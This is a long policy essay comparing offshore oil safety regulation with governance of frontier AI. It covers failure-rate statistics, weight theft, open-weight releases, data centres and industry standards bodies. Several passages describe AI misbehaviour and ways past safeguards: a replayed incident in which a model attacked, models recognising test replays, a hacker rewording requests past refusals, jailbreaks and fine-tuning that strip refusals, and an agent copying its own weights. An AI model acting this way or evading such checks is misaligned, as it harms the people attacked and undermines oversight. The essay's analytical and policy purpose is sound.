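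The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what customers do. If the developer tried 10 requests 100 times each, it would know a good deal about those 10 and much less about the million that arrive the next day. People trying to make the model misbehave will also look for requests the developer didn't test.

The bound stops applying when the model changes or when people use it for something new. At OpenAI's recent pace of a new version every 56 days, a developer would need about 54,000 trials a day to keep the bound at one in a million. That is feasible for short questions that a program can mark, but far harder for agent tasks that run for hours and produce results somebody has to read.

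The same arithmetic explains why oil companies pool their records. To establish the Norwegian figure of 1.2 in 10,000 from its own record, a company would have to drill about 25,000 wells without a blowout. The arithmetic also explains why a long quiet period before a disaster proves so little. Holand found that no loss of well control in American Gulf, British or Norwegian waters caused significant pollution from 1980 to 1999. Twenty years without significant pollution rule out only a rate above 3/20 a year, or about one big spill every seven years. Macondo, a decade later, was consistent with that record even if nothing about drilling had changed.

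### Running an incident again

AI developers have one source of evidence that oil engineers lack. They can rerun a model hundreds or thousands of times in the situation where it misbehaved, changing one condition while keeping the rest the same. Nobody could drill the Macondo well again with all 21 centralisers to see whether the cement would have held.

In the UK AI Security Institute's replay of the Mythos 5 attack, for example, a written instruction not to attack reduced the attacks from every observed run to 3 in 25. An accident investigator can usually only argue that a clearer instruction would have helped, whereas the institute could measure how much it helped. The measurement is rough, because with only 25 runs the true attack rate under the instruction could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. More runs would narrow that range and would require only computing time.

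Before requiring a safeguard, a standards body could ask developers to test whether it would have stopped past incidents. To make that possible, developers would have to keep the exact model version, its instructions, its tools and a copy of the environment, much as investigators recovered the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer from the seabed to examine it.

But a replay starts from the dangerous situation, so it can't show how often that situation comes up in real use. Suppose a model fails in 12 per cent of replays. If one use in 10,000 leads to the same situation, a million uses a day will produce about 12 failures a day. If only one use in 10 million does, there will be about one failure every 12 weeks. The replay result is the same in both cases, but the first might justify withdrawing the model and the second a simple warning.

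Repeating a replay does not fix this, because a thousand runs of one incident are still evidence about one incident. Developers also cannot replay a failure that nobody has noticed. And if a model recognises the replay as a simulation, as some of Anthropic's newer models seem to do, its failure rate in the replay may differ from the rate customers would see.

The missing figures could still be collected. A company that hosts its own models can log every use, which gives it a better starting point than American offshore operators, who did not have to report even their working hours until 2011. The difficulty is choosing a unit, because a million short questions and a million day-long agent tasks are very different amounts of exposure. A body might count hours of agent work with internet access separately from ordinary conversations. API faced a similar choice and accepted an imperfect measure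 that every company could supply.

Even a good rate for one model could be out of date within months. Rates for failures in a company's procedures, such as alarms that nobody follows up, might last longer. Both kinds of rate require exposure figures as well as incident reports. If California's form had a fifth item for the number of comparable uses in the same period, the state could begin to calculate rates. Companies may regard those numbers as trade secrets, but they already send the state confidential descriptions of their worst incidents.

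## Drilling sites and copyable model weights

While a developer runs every copy of its model, California could ask it how often people use the model. Once other people have the weights, nobody can count the uses. Offshore regulators rarely face this problem because a well stays where the company drilled it.

### What a fixed site gives a regulator

In US waters, an oil company first needs a lease from BOEM for a particular block of seabed. It then submits an exploration plan, and it can't start a well until BSEE approves a permit to drill. The government can therefore refuse before any hazard exists. Once work begins, BSEE's inspectors can fly out to the installation to check the equipment and test records. If they find a serious violation, they can order the crew to shut down one component or the whole facility. The Oil Pollution Act makes the leaseholder liable for a spill from its well,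 so the regulator knows whom to hold responsible.

Oil also spreads from a single point. The Macondo spill reached the coasts of several states, but engineers stopped it by capping one well in July 2010, after 87 days. During the spill, the Interior Department suspended drilling at 33 other deepwater wells. A judge blocked the order in June, but the department issued a new one in July and lifted it only in October. The department could suspend drilling because it knew where each well was and who was drilling it.

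API's standards rely on regulators with these powers, so a standard for AI models will be weaker wherever governments can't use similar ones.

Government control of offshore drilling has gaps too. The Deepwater Horizon was a vessel and could sail to another country's waters. Transocean had registered it in the Marshall Islands, which made that country responsible for the vessel's safety. The Marshall Islands left the inspections to private classification societies, which survey ships, and the US Coast Guard examined foreign-registered rigs less thoroughly than American ones. But the foreign flag did not protect BP, which held a US lease on a well in seabed under US control. The well and the lease tied the operation to one place, even though the rig could move.

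US law has no equivalent of a drilling permit for training or releasing an AI model. If a government had these powers, the location of the weights would determine which of them worked.

### A model that runs only on the developer's computers

The US government tested its power to stop a model in June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and did so that night. It described the order as recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

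An offshore crew can't stop that quickly, because it has to make the well safe before leaving. In this respect, a model served from the developer's computers is easier to shut down than a well. The model may run in more than one company's data centres, but the developer knows which ones. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off "all users in all regions".

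The government then let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed restricted, as Constantin (2026) reported on 27 June in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. By 1 July the government had lifted the controls on both models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

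The order worked technically, but its legal basis was unclear. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, and the department had used this power fairly often for chip exports to China. Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says it is legally uncertain whether the government can decide who may use an AI system.

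Officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that it also worked on competitors' models, and that applying the same test to everyone would halt almost all new releases. BSEE's inspectors, by contrast, use a published list that specifies whether each violation calls for a warning, a component shutdown or a facility shutdown. An AI standards body could write a similar list specifying, for example, how much of a model's dangerous ability a bypass must unlock before the developer has to withdraw the model, and what the developer must show to bring it back.

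A developer that can cut off users may still fail to notice which ones it should cut off. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both served models, to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the work was authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and carried on. Shutting a model down also does not undo the break-ins it has already helped with.

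### A stolen copy

A model's weights fit in a file small enough to steal. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes per weight, the file is 640 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A connection that carries one gigabit per second could copy it in about 85 minutes. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, which may be several times larger, but copying one over the same connection would still take a working day at most.

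The thief does not need a data centre either. At one byte per weight, a common way of saving memory, GLM-5.3 needs about 320 gigabytes, and a single server with eight advanced AI chips has more memory than that.

After a theft, a regulator could still inspect the developer and fine it for poor security. An order to stop running the model would be useless, because the thief's copy would keep running after the developer switched off its own. The police could seize the thief's computer if they found it in a country willing to help, but they might not know about the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place. If the thief were a foreign intelligence service, the police could not seize its computers.

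How many copies of stolen weights exist depends on who takes them. A government that stole a leading model would probably keep it secret, and a few copies would do less damage than thousands. But a leak can also make the weights public at once. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted them online. People kept passing on copies despite Meta's takedown requests.

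A barrier diagram for weight theft, drawn like the one for a blowout, would have many barriers on the left side and almost none on the right. A security standard therefore has to concentrate on prevention. A developer can reduce the number of people and machines that can read the weights and cap the rate at which data leaves those machines. At 10 megabits per second, copying the 640-gigabyte file would take about six days instead of 85 minutes, which gives security staff time to notice. The cap does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so the standard has to cover buildings and staff as well as networks. It also has to cover AI agents, because an agent that copied its own weights to an outside computer would create the same problem as a human thief.

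*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes securing model weights among nine safety practices that regulators might require. For frontier AI in general, it recommends starting mostly with broad principles under close oversight and adding more specific rules over time. Close oversight matters more than usual for weight security, because if a regulator discovers a weakness only after a theft, fixing it won't undo the theft.

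### An open-weight release

When a developer publishes its weights, it gives up the same control deliberately and to everyone. It can delete the file from its own website, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it, and it usually does not know who they are. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the result of publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

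Most safeguards depend on the developer controlling access. A company that serves a model can screen requests with a separate program, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users. Someone running a downloaded copy leaves these safeguards out. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and that training stays in the weights. But anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, and AISI considers refusal training often easy to reverse this way. Further training is not always necessary. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by trying again a few times.

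Other tests in 2026 found similarly weak protection. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks it was given by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. None of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with a commercial interest in this comparison, but their result fits the other findings.

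A more promising safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models of proteins. The filtering removed the dangerous ability without much damage to the models' other abilities, but the protection did not necessarily last when someone trained the model further.

A permit could therefore still work for an open-weight model, but only before release. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. A regulator could have blocked the release during those two weeks but could not have undone it afterward, so a standard for open-weight releases needs to be stricter than one for served models, whose developers can correct a mistake later. A test that includes deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards would be a sensible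 minimum.

Inspection, on the other hand, becomes easier, because anyone can examine the weights without the company's permission. AISI uses open models for some of its own safety research. It also says users benefit because they can keep their data private and rely on a model that its developer can't alter or withdraw. That would appeal to a business that lost Fable 5 overnight in June. Some customers therefore want the same feature that makes a recall impossible, which is partly why governments hesitate to prohibit it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

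| Power over an oil site | Served model | Stolen copy | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before work starts | Possible before training and before release | Applied only to the original | Possible once, before release |
| Inspection | Tests, usage logs and security | The developer's security, but not the thief's use | The weights, but not how people use them |
| Order to stop | Works within hours | Works only if the police find the copy | Does not work |
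| Known operator to hold liable | Yes | The developer, for poor security; perhaps not the thief | The publisher, but often not the user |
| Harm from a single point | Many users, but one developer can cut them all off | Wherever the thief runs it | Wherever anyone runs it |

### Similar models a few months later

A dangerous capability can also spread without anyone copying a file, because other developers learn to build models that do the same things. For example, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after the order against Anthropic. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models the government had just shut off, but no order could shut it off once its weights were public.

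Researchers measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached the level of a given open-weight model. The most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses a single index of test scores. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The highest-scoring model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

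Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the organization's own dated estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The latest covers only cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
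| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | About 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall capability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall capability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

The estimates don't show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed, but Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range. The date of measurement also matters, because a lag grows every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use. The leading companies may have reached the same scores privately earlier,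 so their real head start is probably longer.

Suppose the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI required its three members to stop their models from helping attackers break into computers. For roughly three to seven months after a new model's release, the rule would cover most models that could give such help. After that, an attacker could download a similar model from a developer outside the authority, so the rule would only delay the misuse. This is a safety problem, separate from the competitive pressure that outside models put on members.

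A delay of a few months still has value if defenders use it. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own, to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about five months later, as Fasano and colleagues report. But users are protected only once they install the fixes. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. A standard that binds only the leaders could therefore do more good by making them share new models with software maintainers early, and by helping those maintainers deliver fixes faster, than by extending restrictions on the leaders' own customers.

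Uren goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle. Uren thinks governments should focus on securing networks and prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions for years, but a weaker one against using them for a few months while that security work goes on.

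The lag also matters much less for standards about a company's own accidents. If OpenAI had isolated its test agents properly in July 2026, that break-in at Hugging Face would not have happened, no matter what other developers did.

### Data centres and chips

Weights are easy to copy, but producing a frontier model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips working together for weeks or months, in buildings that need a power station's worth of electricity and give off a lot of heat. A government can find such a building, inspect it and cut its power, which is the best reply to the claim that AI has no equivalent of a drilling site.

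Even outsiders can see the buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, because the heat a building gives off shows how much power its computers use. One part of the site had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. In another, the fans looked blurred, which showed that they were turning and that the building was probably in use. They estimated the power supply at 286 megawatts and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it powered.

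Their result was the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Even the top of Horinger's range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

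China's shortage extends well beyond one site. Since 2022, the United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 10 per cent (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit its most important ways to expand.

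The best Chinese model is only three months behind, even though chips are scarce in China. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names three ways in which Chinese companies kept up: they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented chips in data centres just outside China, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026, the US government and American laboratories acted against all three. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, too early to show any effect. If the measures work, the lag should grow in 2027, and a standard that binds the leaders would then gain more time. So far, scarce chips have slowed other developers by only months.

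Chips also limit how much harm a copied model can do. One server can run GLM-5.3, but not the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI ran at once in July. A thief working at that scale would need many more chips and would probably have to rent them from a cloud company, which could check its customers. This limit doesn't hold back a small group that needs only one successful break-in.

### How much of site-based regulation remains

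A government could have almost all of an offshore regulator's powers over models that a company is still testing or serves from its own computers. In the two incidents of July 2026, the agents ran on computers that OpenAI and AISI controlled, and both organisations could switch them off. The people they harmed were elsewhere, as they are in an oil spill, but a regulator would have known where to go. METR's six-day visit to OpenAI shows that outside investigators can work inside a laboratory, although METR needed OpenAI's permission. A government would need a legal right of entry and inspectors who understand the systems. It would need fewer inspectors than offshore regulators do, because only a small number of companies train frontier models, whereas the Gulf of Mexico had 3,500 facilities.

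Satellite pictures can't replace that access, because they can show that a data centre is running but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering everyday questions. The Marshall Islands problem is harder to solve when the site is abroad. The United States could act against BP because the well was in American seabed, but a Chinese developer can train its model in China and publish the weights for Americans to download. The United States would need China's agreement to regulate that site.

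Physical control also weakens with time. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If Horinger grew at that rate, it would reach the present size of Colossus 2 in a little under three years. A licensing threshold that covers only the largest site today would therefore soon cover many ordinary ones. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less earlier.

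Control through sites lasts, for any one capability, from the first training run until someone publishes comparable weights, which has recently happened a few months after the first public release. Sites could remain a way to supervise the newest models until about 2030 if export controls hold and the leading companies keep their weights private and secure. If one of those companies released a model's weights or had them stolen, control through sites would end immediately for that model.

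## Few companies, and what their number does to a standards body

Only a few companies train leading AI models, so only those few could leak or publish the weights. Supporters of an industry standards body can count this as an advantage, since a small group should find it easier to agree on rules and to notice who breaks them. The oil industry has too many companies to be a precedent for this argument, and the nuclear power industry's standards body fits it best.

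### How many companies each industry has

API had more than 400 member companies in January 2011, according to gCaptain's *API response to Deepwater Horizon report* (2011), and more than 625 by December 2015, according to Senate testimony by one of its directors, Milito (2015). Far fewer work offshore, where Nieves-Zárate counts around 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors on the US Outer Continental Shelf. No single company does all the work on a well, so a rule on cementing has to apply to both the operator and the contractor it hires to mix the cement.

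Three companies are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The White House Accord adds Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, although Nvidia mainly makes chips. Amazon and several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, are not far behind. In total, probably about ten companies are close to the frontier. Each also does most of the safety work on its own models, so a standard has fewer organisations to reach.

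### Market share and shared exposure

The number of companies can mislead when they differ greatly in size, because a standards body can cover nearly all the oil production and still miss many of the companies that could have a blowout. In 1998, operators responsible for 98 per cent of US offshore production reported having a safety management programme. In 2009, only 54 per cent of operators had one. Part of the difference is real decline, since the share of production had fallen to about 60 per cent by 2006, but the 2009 figure also counts operators rather than production.

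A company's size also affects whether it will pay for safety. Suppose an accident at any company would lead governments to suspend the whole industry, costing it $60 billion. A safety institute costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of this by one percentage point, saving the industry an expected $600 million a year. If three equal companies share the loss, each gains $200 million a year from the institute, so any of them would fund it alone. If 60 equal companies share the loss, each gains $10 million and has a reason to let the others pay. But if one of the 60 has a third of the market, it gains $200 million and would pay, however many small companies there are.

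In July 2010, after the Macondo blowout, four of the five largest integrated oil companies committed $1 billion to a system for capping blown-out deepwater wells and opened membership to every operator in the Gulf. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that many smaller producers worried about the cost and preferred a cheaper system from the contractor Helix.

The calculation depends on one company's accident hurting all of them. This happened in oil. The government suspended drilling at 33 wells that had nothing to do with BP, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50 per cent, according to early reports. AI companies have less reason to expect this. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 shut down only Anthropic's newest models, and customers who lost Fable 5 that night could switch to OpenAI or Google. A company that gains customers from a rival's accident has much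 less reason to help prevent it, although a worse accident could bring restrictions on every company.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. By 2010 it covered all 26 companies and their 66 sites, and had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or $1.5 million a site.

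INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site, and one or two weeks writing its report. INPO then grades the site from 1 (the best) to 5 (which triggers a shutdown).

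Once a year INPO's president gathers the 26 chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot. Besides being embarrassing, a poor grade costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer sees the grades and charges well-run plants less. A company that left INPO, which none had ever done, would have to show the insurer an equally good form of oversight and would risk losing its cover.

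INPO showed its influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in 1984, its inspectors reported that employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response, and its concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

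Small numbers made much of this practical. Twenty-six executives can meet in one room, and 66 sites need only 33 inspections a year. At the same frequency, the 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico would need 1,750 a year. An AI body could inspect ten companies several times a year.

The nuclear companies were also few, but officials recalled that each had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The accident led them to cooperate, and they could be open with one another because most sold electricity in separate territories. Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers and staff. An engineer on loan from OpenAI to inspect Anthropic might return knowing how Anthropic trains its models. Outside testers would be safer, and some already have access. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that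 METR spent a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four laboratories.

Reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, but INPO can't take all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting the same plants throughout. The public never sees the grades INPO gives plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial.

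### How a standards body can serve its members

A group small enough to agree on safety is also small enough to agree on prices, or on rules that suit its members. A standards body or regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it should control. Suppose the AI authority required $20 million of testing before each release. The companies that founded it would hardly notice the cost, but a start-up might have to give up. The rule could still be right if the start-up's model were as dangerous as theirs, but it would be much harder to defend if it also applied to weak models or exempted the founders' own.

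Safety rules in oil have also threatened small companies. After Macondo, Congress considered raising the $75 million limit on an offshore operator's liability for spill damages, possibly to $10 billion. Smaller producers said they could not afford the insurance, and the effort stalled. The large companies also opposed the change, so they were not using a safety rule to drive out rivals.

Open membership does not prevent capture. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose model code many US states and cities adopt as law, was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against the leading steel-pipe maker in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988).

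A small group can also fail without excluding anyone. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let a few of the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns then underestimated their losses from a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

### Nineteen years of argument over safety management

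The US dispute over compulsory safety management began with the regulator's doubts about its own inspections. In 1989 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then oversaw offshore drilling, asked a panel of outside experts to study the inspections. The panel found that an operator could comply with the rules and still not be safe. An MMS task force recommended requiring every operator to follow a safety management programme approved by the agency.

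MMS outlined such a programme in July 1991 and asked for comments. Many respondents urged it to wait while API wrote a voluntary standard, according to the Minerals Management Service's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (1994). MMS waited, and its staff joined the API subcommittee that wrote Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), which API published in May 1993. About 600 people attended workshops on how to use it. In June 1994 MMS postponed its own rule for at least two more years to see how many companies adopted RP 75. MMS planned some checks of its own, but a committee of API and another industry group would run the main survey, so the industry would collect much of the evidence on whether it needed a compulsory rule.

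Adoption was almost complete in 1998 and then declined. When the Minerals Management Service (MMS) raised the idea of a compulsory rule again in 2006, it received eight comments, four supporting a comprehensive system and four preferring to keep it voluntary, according to its *Safety and Environmental Management Systems*. In June 2009 MMS proposed to make four parts of such a programme compulsory: analysing hazards, managing changes, writing operating procedures and keeping equipment sound.

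API objected. According to Nieves-Zárate, it argued that the industry had an admirable safety record, that voluntary programmes could suit each company's culture, and that a detailed plan on paper would not ensure better performance. Most of the 61 sets of comments also favoured a voluntary system. MMS had not finished the rule when the Macondo well blew out. In October 2010, MMS's successor made all of RP 75 compulsory, 19 years after the first notice.

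Complying with the rule cost little compared with an accident. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) estimated that starting a programme would cost $147,000 for an operator with little activity and $365,000 for one with a moderate amount. The most active operators would have no start-up costs because they all already had programmes.

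This last detail supports API's point about paper plans. BP was a leading operator in the Gulf, so it almost certainly had a safety management programme when the Macondo well blew out. In the third round of later audits, which covered 52 programmes, every operator had a written programme, but half of the deficiencies concerned putting it into practice. The first compulsory audits came after the blowout, which killed eleven people. A compulsory rule in 1991 might not have prevented the disaster, but it would have given the regulator 19 years to learn how to tell a working programme from a paper one.

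### The National Commission's criticism and API's reply

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that lobbying had compromised API's work on standards. It also thought that a body that works by consensus was the wrong one to lead a major change in safety. It recommended a separate safety institute, modelled partly on INPO. Chief executives would lead the institute, its audits would come with rewards and sanctions, and outsiders would evaluate it after five years. If it had improved safety, the regulator could make membership a condition of drilling.

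API replied on 11 January 2011, the day the report came out. It complained that the commission had cast doubt on an entire industry after studying one accident. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) cited more than 235 API standards for exploration and production. API welcomed the call for more funding for the regulator. Marine Log noted that the statement did not directly address the criticism of API's role.

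The complaint about a single accident has some force against the commission's claim that the whole industry lacked a safety culture, since the commission also described impressive improvements at ExxonMobil. It is weak against the criticism of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which rested on two decades of disputes over rules and on what industry officials had told the commission. API made a better defence in other testimony, where it said that the regulator's staff helped to develop its standards. But the regulator, MMS, had helped to develop RP 75 and still put off its own rule.

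API did not separate its lobbying from its standards work afterwards. In December 2015 Milito told the Senate that he advocated for offshore safety and was "extensively engaged" in developing API's standards. In the same testimony he opposed parts of a proposed federal rule on well control, though he called much of it sensible. More than 300 experts from over 70 companies had worked on the industry's comments. The regulator would have had trouble finding that knowledge elsewhere, but it came through an organisation with a financial interest in the result.

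### The Center for Offshore Safety

API created its own version of the institute, the Center for Offshore Safety, in March 2011. It said the center would belong to its standards and certification arm, which had separate funding and regular outside audits. McIntyre (2011) was sceptical in *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*. The separate funding did not make the center independent of API, which approves its board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews what it publishes. The board has up to 24 seats for producers, contractors, service companies and industry associations, and none for workers.

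The center had 20 members in 2016 and 18 in March 2021. Eleven of the 18 were operators, fewer than one in five of the operators working offshore. API requires its offshore members to join the center, so either most offshore operators don't belong to API or API doesn't enforce its rule. The National Academies suggested that the annual fee and the duty to share audit data may discourage companies from joining.

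The center has still been useful. Besides making the audits more consistent, it publishes safety data that members share in confidence. In June 2025 the US Chemical Safety Board accepted API's fourth edition of RP 75 as an adequate response to one of its Macondo recommendations. The board warmly praised the center in the same decision (Messer 2025, *Board Action Report*). Nieves-Zárate had judged the new edition less favourably, finding that it still lacked a goal for reducing risk and a focus on major hazards.

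Overall, the regulator relied on API more after the disaster than before, because API had the experts the regulator lacked. Frontier AI developers have the same advantage over governments, so an authority they run could become hard to replace even if it performed badly.

### Independence and sanctions for the AI authority

INPO has worked with a board made up mostly of industry chief executives, so a standards body does not have to be independent of its industry to work. But INPO had a regulator and an insurer behind it, and its members had a strong common interest in preventing another accident. The AI authority has none of these yet.

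| Body | Members | What a poor performer faces | What a company that leaves faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, 2010 | All 26 companies running US reactors | A bad grade in front of its peers, dearer insurance, and a report to the regulator if the problem is serious | Possible loss of insurance |
| Center for Offshore Safety, 2021 | 18 companies | Penalties from the federal regulator | The same federal rules and audits |
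| Planned AI authority | Three founding companies | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |

Without outside pressure, the authority would need more independence than INPO to be credible. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding of AI evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. It proposes that AI companies could fund shared testing equipment but not the writing of safety specifications. It also warns that a majority of public members on the board, which FINRA requires, may not be enough if those members develop conflicts of interest.

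Gadinis finds a model in accounting. The profession founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The firms still had the expertise but no longer controlled the standard-setters' pay. An AI authority could copy this arrangement if somebody with the power to refuse its standards insisted on it.

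Gadinis would not give the job to a federal agency, because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 left the president in control of nearly all such agencies. Others defend private bodies because government lacks staff and moves slowly. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) sets out that case, but adds that audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed and faces constitutional barriers. One barrier dates from 1936, when the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with most miners, set working hours for the rest of the industry. A government agency would probably have to approve the authority's rules before they could bind other developers.

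Hassabis's original proposal included a real sanction. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of offering them in the United States. The commission suggested the same sequence for oil, but the regulator never made membership of the center compulsory. If a law set the date for compulsory submission at the start, the companies would find it harder to remain in the voluntary stage for 19 years.

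### Antitrust law

Oil executives told the commission they would need assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. AI companies already face such a claim from chatbot subscribers, who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The suit concerns those statements and was filed six days before the first detailed report on the planned authority.

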